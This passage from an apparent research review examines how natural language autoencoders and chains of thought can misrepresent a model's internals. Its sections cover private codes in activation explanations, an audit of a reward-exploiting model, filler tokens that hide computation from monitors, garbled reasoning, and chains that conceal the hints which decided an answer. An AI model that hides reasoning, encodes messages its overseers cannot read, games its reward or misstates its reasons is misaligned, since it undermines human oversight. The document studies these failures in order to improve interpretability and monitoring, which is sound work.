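The reconstruction depended most on "paint", which describes an event that the model hadn't read about. The word must have given the reconstructor some other information about the activation, as "cat" stands for "dog" in the swapped vocabulary. "Shell" is an invention that the reconstruction does not need. Both words are false of the story and, in their ordinary meanings, have no basis in the activation, but only "paint" also works as a code.

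Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. Dingeto then tested the explanations with a separately trained reconstructor. In the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from a range of 0.53 to 0.89 to a range of 0.08 to 0.23. True claims kept their importance, so the drop did not occur simply because the second reconstructor was worse at its task.

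A claim can also be true by luck. For the same story, a verbalizer for a differently trained target model correctly wrote that Mia goes on to juggle. The activation came from a point before the juggling, and flipping the word did not change the score. A judge with the full story would mark the claim correct, even though the verbalizer had only guessed.

### Answers from the verbalizer's own knowledge

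A verbalizer is a language model, so it can also draw on facts it learned in its own training. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two older methods have this problem. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of every token in a text. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a model that has not been trained for the task.

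A common test for these methods uses questions about facts related to the input, such as the currency of a country it names. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that received the input text but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this model averaged 64% correct, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, it scored 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has extracted the target model's knowledge. The verbalizer may have identified the country named in the text and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

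To test whether this was feasible, Li and colleagues trained another model to recover the input text from the activations. They then gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama model, which answered about as well on average as LIT did with direct access to the activations. So the activations contained enough of the input for a verbalizer to answer by recovering the text.

The researchers then invented people and trained the target model on their biographies, so that it learned facts the verbalizer had not. In one version, attributes such as country and favorite food matched what the person's name might suggest, and LIT identified the country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbalizer gave the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With wholly invented names and attributes,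 both methods scored 0%.

The facts may have been hard to find in the layers that Li and colleagues used, so these failures don't prove that the verbalizers ignored available information. The reverse experiment is more direct. They taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A verbalizer that described only the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45% on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some correct answers may have been luck, especially for Patchscopes, which gets many attempts at each question, but the invented facts could not have come from the target.

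NLAs differ from these methods because the verbalizer isn't given a specific question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this makes its claims stronger evidence. A question about whether the user is Russian could prompt a plausible guess, but no such question prompts an NLA to mention Russian. They accept, however, that the verbalizer could still infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

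Their audit of the reward-exploiting version of Claude Haiku 3.5 raises this question. That model had learned about its biases from invented documents describing a University of Oxford study, and the NLA's explanations sometimes named the study. The researchers had started the NLA from the same model, so its weights already encoded some information from the documents. A small hint in the activation could have been enough for the verbalizer to name the study. This matters mainly to an auditor who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment, rather than only what it had learned. The NLAs for later layers did not mention reward models, so if they started from the same weights, the activation must have had some effect on the explanations.

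The opposite mismatch occurs in arithmetic, where the activation contains an answer that the verbalizer fails to report. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev recorded activations at the end of expressions such as "4 * 7 = ". For problems with two-digit answers, none of the 50 descriptions gave the exact answer, and only 52% contained its first digit. The descriptions mostly gave numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15 regardless of the problem. A linear probe on the same kind of activation identified the first digit every time. The probe's accuracy is evidence that the descriptions left out or misstated something in the activation, which a comparison with the passage could not have shown.

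### Identifying a state without explaining it

Claims about the computation are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an imagined explanation in which a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is described as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the state, while the clause about softening bad news characterizes it by describing what it does.

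The reconstructor may need only the identifying part, in which case deleting the clause about bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing that clause with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. A false clause that led to nearly the same activation would score about as well as the true one.

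Šekrst and Geld accept that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered both the reconstruction and the model's behavior. They say this shows that the word picks out a state connected to the model's choice, but not whether that state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers.

They make the same objection to the evidence that NLAs detect when a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that mentions of testing became more common on evaluation transcripts and less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way. The results therefore support the claim that the model represents some difference between tests and ordinary use, but not necessarily that it believes it is being tested.

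Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* offers minor evidence about a causal claim. Sood asked models questions with and without an influence, such as a user's opinion or a supposed survey result, and recorded whether it changed the answer. He then used simple classifiers to predict this from NLA explanations. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random case where the answer changed above one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. On survey questions, the classifiers scored about 0.58 to 0.60 when predicting whether the answer had changed, but at least 0.98 when predicting which answer the model gave. When the influence was a supposed survey result, a probe on the activations scored 0.859, compared with 0.577 for a classifier on the explanations, so the activations contained relevant information that the explanations lacked.

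Sood also appended a sentence to 200 explanations for each of two NLAs, stating either that the user's opinion had influenced the model or that it had not. Reconstruction was no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and it was worse with either than with an unrelated sentence of similar length. This fits the idea that training does not reward the verbalizer for reporting the causal link. But the appended sentences differ from the text the reconstructor was trained on, so it may have failed to use the information because of how it was presented.

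Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers test a sample of characterizing claims by intervention, and report characterizing claims separately from claims that identify a state. If an edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the claim would remain unverified. If it does, researchers could use the difference to steer the model and see whether its behavior changes as the claim implies. For high-stakes uses such as audits, a claim would have to pass a check like this before anyone relied on it.

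They would also treat the confabulation rate for checkable claims as the minimum rate for claims that nobody can check. This is a sensible precaution, but the minimum is unproven. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees the two rates are equal, and a verbalizer that often gets names wrong might be more accurate about broad features of a model's processing.

### Repeating the passage

An explanation that copied the passage would make no false claims about it, but it wouldn't show which parts the model was using or what the model had inferred from them.

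Some repetition can still be useful. An explanation that quotes one sentence from a long passage may show which part the model still represents at that token, but not what the model does with it.

The LessWrong post on the Qwen 3.6-27B NLA cites another post on the site in which a language model wrote descriptions from the text without seeing the activations. Those descriptions reportedly led to reconstructions about as good as those from the real verbalizer's descriptions. The first post gives no figures, so this second-hand result deserves caution. If it holds, a good reconstruction doesn't show that the verbalizer read anything from the activation beyond what a capable reader could have guessed from the passage.

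The result is plausible because in the warm start, Claude similarly guesses from the text alone what a model must be thinking. The comparison challenges the claim that the real verbalizer's explanations reveal more than the passage does, but it doesn't show that the verbalizer is guessing. The verbalizer never sees the passage, so whatever it gets right about a particular passage must depend on the activation.

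Dingeto tested the released Qwen NLA by replacing its explanations with the passage that the target model had read. The original explanations scored 0.84, the passage 0.27, and a paraphrase of the passage 0.24. Dingeto concludes that the explanations carry information well beyond a restatement of the input, and that the reconstructor's familiarity with their style accounts for only part of the gap.

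The low score for the raw text is only weak evidence that the text lacks information, because the complete text determines the activation. The reconstructor was trained to read short explanations inside a fixed prompt, not to process the passage as the target would. A reconstructor trained on passages might score much higher. This mismatch could also reconcile Dingeto's result with the second-hand finding, since a description written in the format the reconstructor was trained on could work far better than the passage it came from.

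### Rewarding true claims

The post describes rewarding the Qwen 3.6-27B NLA for names and numbers that appear in the source text, which made more of these details match without hurting reconstruction. Ten language model judges preferred the new verbalizer's explanations 83.6% of the time. In an earlier comparison, the same judges preferred explanations written after ordinary reinforcement learning to those written before it 54.5% of the time, close to chance.

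But the new reward doesn't depend on whether a name is relevant to the activation. It also encourages the verbalizer to copy from the passage, which would make explanations more accurate but less informative to an auditor.

The reward could discourage the most useful claims. In the rigged-tool case, the source text contained the tool's answer, 492, while the explanations showed that the model had worked out 491. Before the model wrote 491, a program that searched the text would have marked 491 as an error and 492 as correct. Rewarding matches with the passage would be safer for claims explicitly about the passage than for claims about what the model represents.

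Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up because the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that scored better, but a separate audit found essentially no improvement. At the 0.05 threshold, the share of such claims was 2.1% before the change and either 2.5% or 2.0% afterward, depending on the training method. Choosing the most truthful of five explanations lowered the rate of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

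### Training the target model instead

Dingeto's alternative is to change the target model so that certain information becomes easier to read from its activations. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the target during training. Each one has to recover chosen facts from an activation, such as whether a particular word occurred in the recent text. The training loss becomes

L = L_LM + w · L_heads

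where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, L_heads is the error of the added predictors, and w sets how much that error counts. The correct answers for the predictors come from the text itself, so this part of the training gives the model no reason to develop a code with a reconstructor.

In the artificial stories, new verbalizers trained on RECAP models described the chosen details almost perfectly, and no private codes appeared in any of the five main runs. The effect was smaller in Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. With RECAP, 44% of the context words its verbalizer stated were true, compared with 6% without it. Some false words still affected the reconstruction.

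Probes benefited more from RECAP than the verbalizer did. On the same ranking measure that Sood used, a probe separated the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with a score of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto also edited explanations to include the false words that would lower the reconstruction score least. The probe still detected these falsehoods with a score of 0.952 on the RECAP model, but did no better than chance on the model without RECAP. Checking claims against the activation was much more reliable than relying on the reconstruction score.

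RECAP protects only the information that researchers choose in advance. For words outside the chosen set, Dingeto found no advantage over the ordinary model. Most of the benefit was also gone after 250 steps of continued training without the predictors. Using RECAP to audit an existing model requires training that model further, which may change the behavior researchers are trying to study.

Even when a claim passes the probe, we may learn little from it about the computation. When Dingeto replaced activations containing the chosen information, which a probe could read, the model's behavior barely changed, so the model hardly seemed to use that information.

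## What happens when a verbalizer is trained on false explanations?

During the warm start, both halves of an NLA learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what the target model is thinking. In 2026, Zhang and Turner tested whether these guesses affect how truthful the trained NLA's explanations are by training several NLAs that differed only in what Claude wrote for the warm start. Denamganaï reports that an NLA that started from deliberately false explanations reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, but fewer than 1% of its claims were true of the text.

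### The setup

Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's released code, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target model. They trained on 20,000 web documents instead of the standard configuration's 100,000. In the warm start, Claude named only two or three features of each snippet. They then ran about 780 steps of reinforcement learning, limiting explanations to 150 tokens. The normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below the 0.75 that Anthropic's version reached with more data.

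To measure truth, the researchers generated explanations for 1,000 passages that the NLAs had not seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the passage. The researchers called true claims "plausible" because they could check them only against the text, not against the model's computation. Claude could give partial credit, so the reported percentages may include claims that were only partly true.

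### Two experiments with Carthage

The first two experiments tested whether irrelevant material in Claude's guesses would survive training. In one, the researchers ended every guess with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," a line borrowed from the Roman senator Cato the Elder. They chose it because Qwen almost certainly has no such opinion. If the sentence had survived, the NLA would have made Qwen appear to hold a view that came entirely from the warm start.

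After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the sentence, but it stopped within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers think this happened because the sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up part of the 150-token limit without giving the reconstructor any information. The verbalizer could get a higher reward by using those tokens for text that varied with the activation.

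The KL penalty should have discouraged this change, but only mildly. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer begins the Carthage sentence with probability 0.99, and training lowers this to 0.01. The divergence at that point is about 4.5, but it counts only once per explanation, and omitting the sentence frees tokens in every explanation.

In the other experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. This was harder to remove than a separate sentence, but the share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations still mentioned Carthage, including one about Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection for it.

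These results are mildly reassuring because they show that reinforcement learning can remove a bias that Claude introduces. But it removed the Carthage material for being useless for reconstruction, not for being false, so it would not discourage a false claim that helped the reconstructor.

### Starting from false explanations

For the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude to identify the same kind of features, but then to write related nonsense that was completely false. The last statement had to give a false description of the end of the snippet.

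In its false explanations, Claude almost always quoted the snippet's ending correctly. One snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off after the words "flour or wheat". Claude correctly gave "wheat" as the last word, but falsely wrote that it ended a digression about Japanese pottery and that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Claude sometimes let other true statements through. In a false explanation of a text about a Beethoven thesaurus, it correctly described the document as library cataloguing.

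The false texts were much harder for the reconstructor to use at first. After the warm start, the reconstructor trained on them reached an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the one trained on normal guesses. These scores seem to measure how well each reconstructor did with Claude's own texts, rather than the whole round trip, which would explain why 0.61 is well above the 0.3 to 0.4 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically saw after a warm start.

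Reinforcement learning then removed nearly all of the difference in reconstruction but left a large difference in truth.

| Measure | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the NLA after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

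Denamganaï takes these results as a sign that training for reconstruction does not select against false claims. It may select against them very weakly, since the false-start verbalizer's rate of true claims rose, though unsteadily. But the normal verbalizer lost almost two-thirds of its true claims during the same kind of training.

That decline also suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged confabulation in the Qwen NLA, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it probably doesn't. The models, the amount of data and the judges all differed, so we can't tell which difference matters.

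The KL penalty may also have helped keep the false-start verbalizer's explanations false. The warm-started version wrote almost nothing true, so moving toward true explanations would have lowered the verbalizer's reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a verbalizer would write if it were trained for reconstruction alone. But the same penalty should have protected the normal verbalizer's true claims, and most of them disappeared anyway.

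The result shows that an NLA can lose most of its few true claims while its FVE falls by only about 0.02. More than 92% of the normal verbalizer's claims were also false, so the result does not show how an NLA whose explanations were mostly true would compare. Its FVE might or might not be much higher than either verbalizer's.

### The same passage explained twice

One test passage recommends following a set on a squat machine with an exercise in which another person provides the resistance. It breaks off mid-word, at "a manual exer". The table gives excerpts from the two explanations.

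| Part of the explanation | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | "Exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing" | "a book on exercise book design" |
| End of an invented quotation | "requiring a lengthy exer" | "include a general exer" |
| Last token | "exer" | "exer" |

The normal explanation is somewhat better, since the passage reads like marketing and is not about a book. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 both picked it when they had to choose. But the passage contains neither quotation, and the rest of both explanations is mostly invented.

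The invented quotations still resemble the passage in that all three end with "a", an adjective and "exer". A judge who treats each quotation as one claim will mark it false, but the reconstructor, like an ordinary reader, can learn quite a lot from its last few words about where the passage breaks off.

The scoring rules may be one reason the reported rates of true claims are so low. The researchers told the judge to be lenient with partial credit, but also to score nonsensical claims 0 and count only one or two claims per sentence. A long sentence with one correct detail and four wrong ones could therefore score close to 0. Denamganaï also points out that the researchers did not check how well a language model judges plausibility. The comparison between the two verbalizers is more reliable than either rate alone, since the same judge scored both.

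The low rates may not apply to larger models either. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and already dated model, and trained on a fifth of the usual documents. In the Opus 4.6 NLA, by contrast, the passage supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details, although the NLA's FVE was only 0.61.

Some of the claims the judge marked false may also have correctly described how Qwen misread the text. This is unlikely to account for many of them, because a model that misread almost everything would predict text poorly.

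### Filler or code?

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why such false text can lead to good reconstructions. The reconstructor may need only a few true elements, above all the correctly quoted last token. It may also learn a pattern in how the false claims relate to the text.

In subliminal learning, a language model told to prefer a certain animal also shows different preferences among numbers, and another model trained on those number preferences picks up the preference for the animal. False explanations could carry information in a similar way. Claude might tend to invent one kind of falsehood for texts about exercise and another for texts about cooking. A reconstructor trained on enough of these falsehoods could infer the topic from them, even if no person would see the connection.

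To show the difference, suppose each passage in the four-animal example is still about a dog, a cat, a horse or a sheep, but now ends in either "slept" or "ate", with every combination equally common. The activation keeps its four numbers for the animal and gains a fifth, which is 1.5 for "slept" and −1.5 for "ate". The animal contributes 0.75 to the variance and the last word contributes 2.25, for a total of 3.

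Suppose a verbalizer always quotes the last word correctly and always names the wrong animal. If it picks one of the three wrong animals at random, the reconstructor can infer from the word "cat" only that the animal is not a cat. It does best by putting a weight of 1/3 on each of the other three animals, which gives an error of 2/3 and an FVE of 1 − 0.667/3 ≈ 0.78. The last word alone would give an FVE of 0.75, so the false names add only about 0.03. If the verbalizer instead always writes "cat" for the dog, "horse" for the cat and so on, the reconstructor can learn which animal each name stands for and reach an FVE of 1.

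Random and systematic falsehoods look the same to a plain-English reader, who gets the last word right and the animal wrong in both cases, for an FVE of 0.33.

If the first explanation is correct, most of the text in the false-start NLA's explanations is unfaithful filler. It misleads people but doesn't hide information from them, because the reconstructor gets little from it either. If the second is correct, the text is a code, so it is illegible as well as unfaithful. The strict version of the separate-failures view rules out that combination. Researchers could delete filler with almost no harm to reconstruction, but deleting a code would lose information that they might want to translate.

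In an intermediate case, the reconstructor may use themes that the false claims share with the passage. Claude was instructed to write falsehoods related to the true features, so the claims were bound to share some themes. Someone who believes the false claim that a passage describes a book about exercise is wrong about the book but still learns that the passage involves exercise. The shared themes would be a pattern in the false claims, as in the second explanation, but not a code, because an ordinary reader can see them.

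### Evidence that the last token matters most

Tests on Gemma 3 12B in *Some observations about NLA explanations* give the first explanation some support. Removing the paragraph about the last token did far more damage than removing the other two. The post also reports that activations at complete words were easy to reconstruct, while those at spaces and punctuation marks were hard. Its author suggests that a word such as "rhythmic" already reveals much of what the model is likely to be representing, while a space could occur almost anywhere.

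But the other paragraphs may not be pure filler. In the author's tests, replacing them with paragraphs from a randomly chosen explanation consistently made reconstruction worse than removing them did, so their text does affect reconstruction. *NLA thought anchors* also found that the first sentence mattered most for activations from math problems, so the last token is not always the most important part.

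Zhang and Turner tested the first explanation by training another NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's explanations. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, so an NLA can do nearly as well without the opening paragraphs. This doesn't show that the last token is enough by itself, because the last paragraph also describes the token's role and what should come next, and reinforcement learning could have added other information in place of the missing paragraphs.

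In the online discussion of these results, a commenter asked what would happen if the warm start used the last few sentences or tokens of each snippet instead of Claude's guesses. Another participant then trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens. Its reconstructor did very well when given the real tokens, with an FVE of 0.81. This supports the suspicion that raw passages scored poorly in Dingeto's test partly because the reconstructor there had learned to work from explanations rather than raw text.

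However, the verbalizer was very bad at recovering the tokens from the activation. After the warm start, the round-trip FVE was only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new normal NLA. Reinforcement learning raised both to about 0.67. The participant did not know why neither reached the earlier 0.70, and had little confidence in the results of such a quick experiment.

The quotations that this verbalizer produced were almost entirely invented, but they weren't random:

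- For a text in which one web development company warned a television network that another was cheating it, the verbalizer wrote about a customer's search for a trustworthy web developer. It ended on the correct last token, "a".
- For a passage by Aristophanes on what we can learn from enemies, it wrote about friendship instead. It matched the old-fashioned tone and repeated the closing words, "it will be better for".
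- For a text about paleo recipes, it wrote about a paleo cookbook and ended on the correct last token, "macaron".

These texts are false as quotations. They make hardly any claims about the passage, so a judge who checks claims would have little to check. But a reader could learn the topic of the first and third passages and the tone of the second. The last token was right each time, as the first explanation predicts, but the verbalizer also conveyed a rough impression of the passage, which suggests that the reconstructor uses more than the last token.

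Normal guesses, false guesses, last paragraphs and quotations all led to an FVE between 0.67 and 0.70. This may be because the 150-token limit and the verbalizer's ability to read activations cap FVE at a level that many kinds of text can reach. The participant similarly concluded that there are many ways to reconstruct well and that FVE doesn't closely track truth or usefulness.

### A test to separate the explanations

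Researchers could test whether the false claims are filler or code by editing them in the false-start NLA's explanations while leaving the quoted last token unchanged. The edits have to replace the claims with different ones, because a paraphrase would leave such a code intact.

They also have to replace many claims at once. Denamganaï measured the effects of small edits on the released Qwen NLA as angles between activations. The reconstruction was normally about 22 degrees from the true activation, and changing one token moved it by 1.6 degrees. Because this movement was almost at right angles to the existing error, changing one claim to a false one increased the error by only 0.06 degrees. Similarly, someone 22 meters from a post who steps 1.6 meters sideways ends up only about 6 centimeters farther from it. Using an explanation from a different conversation increased the error by almost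 24 degrees. A test that changed one claim at a time could therefore miss a code spread over the whole text.

The table shows what each account predicts.

| Edit to all the false claims | Filler | Shared theme | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | Little change | FVE falls | FVE falls |
| Replace them with false claims on another theme | Little change | FVE falls | FVE falls |
| Replace them with other false claims on the same theme | Little change | Little change | FVE falls |

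The last row is the most useful, because only a code depends on which falsehood the verbalizer wrote. For example, researchers could change "a book on exercise" to "a film about exercise" and make similar changes throughout. If the FVE stayed at about 0.68, the specific falsehood would not matter. If it fell sharply, the reconstructor would be using "book" to mean something that an ordinary reader can't see. Deletion is less reliable because it also gives the reconstructor a shorter text than usual.

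The replacements would need to be checked for a change in meaning. In Denamganaï's experiments, a language model rewrote explanations to falsify a single claim, but a judge confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48% of cases. Many of the failed rewrites replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "benefits" with "advantages". Edits like these would leave a code mostly intact and make it look like filler.

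Researchers could also give the false-start verbalizer's explanations to an independent reconstructor, like the one Dingeto used. The reconstructor from Zhang and Turner's normal NLA is suitable because it was trained on Claude's ordinary guesses, not the false ones. It should do almost as well as the original reconstructor if the last token and the theme carry the information, but much worse if the false claims are a code, because it never learned that code. A low score would still need a control for style, such as normal explanations rewritten in the false-start verbalizer's format, since the second reconstructor might also do badly with true explanations written in an unfamiliar way.

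## Does the distinction carry over to chains of thought and feature labels?

The strange passages in some chains of thought could also be filler or code. But a model takes its own chain of thought as input while generating the rest, so the text is part of the computation that leads to the answer. An NLA's target model never receives the verbalizer's explanation, so deleting the explanation wouldn't change what the target does.

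A chain of thought can be useful to a model without describing the model's internals. If a model has to add 20, 35 and 17, it can write "20 + 35 is 55" and use that partial sum later. That line is about arithmetic, and it becomes a claim about the model only when someone takes it to show how the model reached its answer.

### Text that helps without saying anything

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models on three synthetic reasoning tasks in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Filler tokens unrelated to the task raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, though the benefit varied with the model and the tokens used. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden constraint in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) without getting worse at its main task.

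Filler tokens probably help because each extra token, whatever it is, gives the network another set of activations to compute with. If so, the filler is neither illegible nor unfaithful in the senses used for NLAs, because it contains no hidden message and no claim. But someone monitoring the chain still misses the computation. An NLA can't fail this way, because only text passes from the verbalizer to the reconstructor.

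Ordinary training might not teach models to do this. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences about which filler to write, but neither it nor supervised training produced a benefit that lasted at test time.

### Garbled reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 study, covered 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final responses. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models trained the same way, larger models tended to write less legible reasoning, and legibility also fell as questions got harder.

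The study scored illegibility in chunks of about 5,000 characters, usually five to ten per chain, with higher scores for harder-to-read text. To test whether the models needed the garbled text, it cut chains off where the score went above 6 and made the model answer immediately, and accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the illegible parts contribute to performance, but the study leaves open whether they are steganography, leftovers that no longer do anything, or some other product of training.

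A commenter in an online discussion objected that the cut also removes any readable reasoning that comes later. Suppose a model writes "20 + 35 is 55, marinade marinade, 55 + 17 is 72". If we cut the chain at the first "marinade", the model loses its final sum and may well get the answer wrong, even if "marinade" played no part in the calculation. Summaries of NLA explanations have a similar problem, because they change both the content and the wording.

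Repeating the experiment with chunks of 500 characters gave similar results. This makes it less likely that cutting at the large chunks removed much readable text at the point of the cut, but the cut still removes everything after it.

The commenter suggested deleting only the nonsense words. The author replied that even capable models have trouble identifying them. One garbled sentence about chemistry ended with "three product calculation", and the answer to the question was three, but a Claude model could not explain the sentence when the author asked it to.

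They also disagreed about how a model would perform if it were trained on chains with the illegible content removed, an experiment neither had run. The commenter was 90% confident that performance would drop by no more than 3%. The author expected a larger drop for chains as garbled as those of OpenAI's o3. The 53% probably overstates what the garbled words contribute, though we can't be sure without that experiment.

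### Shorthand and its readers

The title of the LessWrong post *The Unintelligibility is Ours* attributes the problem to the chains' readers. One commenter compared o3's reasoning before safety training to personal notes on a phone, written in a shorthand that developed over time and that nobody else could read. Some words do seem to have acquired special meanings, such as "watchers", which referred to human overseers in several chains.

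Private shorthand is illegible by the ordinary-reading definition, no matter whose fault that is. But the remedy depends on whether the words are shorthand or meaningless, because a glossary could make shorthand readable but wouldn't help with words that mean nothing.

Phrases such as o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" are hard to explain as shorthand, since repeating a word saves no space. A commenter attributed them to drift, saying nothing in training gave o3 a reason to keep writing like a person. Another said the repetition seems to come mostly from safety training, while some words had changed meaning earlier. The post's author considers the repetition a flaw that better training would remove.

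The participants also disagreed about how common such text is. One had read chains from many developers and found none as unintelligible as OpenAI's, so he or she doubted the 2025 study's results for R1. DeepSeek had given R1 extra training partly to fix the unreadable reasoning of R1-Zero, yet the study's illegibility scores were close, at 4.30 for R1 and 4.59 for R1-Zero. Either the extra training did little, or the scores don't closely match what a person would find unreadable.

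### Newer models and other measures

Developers have since released several generations of models, so the 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Evidence about newer models is mixed. A commenter on the same post quoted figures from the evaluator Apollo Research. According to these, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a reader who knew both languages could have followed them, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

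*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) replaces the question of whether text looks readable with whether a weaker model can use it. The weaker model receives the first part of a stronger model's chain and has to continue it. The paper also measures length, backtracking and redundancy, which it defines for each step s_i as

Redundancy(s_i) = max sim(s_i, s_j), over all earlier steps s_j,

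where sim compares numerical representations of the two steps. A step that repeats an earlier one almost exactly scores close to 1.

A weaker model's success depends on whether the reasoning is correct as well as readable. If a chain of thought clearly includes the step 20 + 35 = 65, the weaker model may understand it perfectly and still get the wrong total.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the chain includes the reasoning behind the answer. To check the scores, the researchers deliberately damaged real chains. Encoding a chain in Base64 (which turns text into strings of letters and digits) or rewriting it in a fictional language lowered legibility from near 100% to between 0 and 50%. Removing the most important step lowered coverage but often left the remaining text as legible as before.

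These two scores separate unreadable reasoning from missing reasoning, but neither measures whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. A clear and complete proof would score well on both even if the model had taken its answer from a hint.

### Readable reasoning that misstates the cause

Models sometimes take an answer from a hint and present a derivation as its source. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reviews experiments that added a suggested answer to the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, a trigonometry question came with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote several steps, with invented arithmetic, that ended in 4. An analysis of its internals found that those steps had little effect on the answer.

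In an earlier experiment, researchers ordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the pattern never appeared in their written reasoning. Models also correct mistakes without marking the correction. One chain of thought gave a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then used the correct value, 13, when adding up the sides. Anyone who carried the 16 forward would have reached a different total.

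Barez and colleagues worry that researchers rely on this text anyway. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among medical papers (16 of 42) and papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27), though these samples are small.

By their standard, a faithful chain must reason soundly and disclose the relevant causes, and the answer must depend on it. They would test dependence by reversing what a step asserts, much as Dingeto flips claims in NLA explanations. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.

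Requiring a faithful chain of thought to reason soundly departs from Jacovi and Goldberg, who want an explanation of a mistake to show how the model went wrong. Under that requirement, a chain that accurately showed a model applying a bad rule could still count as unfaithful.

### Omission or falsehood?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They gave three small Llama and Gemma models questions with hints attached. Under the usual test, a chain is unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the chain doesn't mention it. By that test, at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful.

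But other tests gave different results for many of the same chains. One test changes the model's weights to make it forget a single reasoning step, and the chain counts as faithful if this changes the answer for at least one step. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the flagged chains that the researchers could examine passed this test.

The researchers also reasoned that a model that omits a hint for lack of space should mention it eventually if it gets more attempts. For each question they calculated

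faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of sampled chains that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, the average for Gemma came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, more attempts made little difference.

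This is weaker evidence of incompleteness than it may seem. Any model that occasionally mentions the hint will probably do so at least once in enough attempts. A model that mentions it in 13% of chains would score about 0.89 at k = 16, but a reader of a single chain would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

Their causal test is more informative. They took a chain that the model had written with the hint present, but that didn't mention it, and attached it to the question without the hint. They then measured

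indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)],

where p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question without the hint, c is the model's original chain and c_h is the chain it wrote under the hint's influence. If swapping the chains raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.30 on average, the indirect effect would be 0.20. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the effect was reliably different from zero for every model and task, so the chains were not just stories told after the fact.

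However, a false argument can lead a model to an answer as effectively as a true one, so the test can show that the model used the text without showing that the text gives the real reasons for the answer.

Not mentioning the professor's opinion is only an omission, but a chain of thought makes a false claim about the cause if it includes "I chose C because the other options are impossible" when that opinion decided the answer. A test that only checks for mentions of the hint gives both chains the same result.

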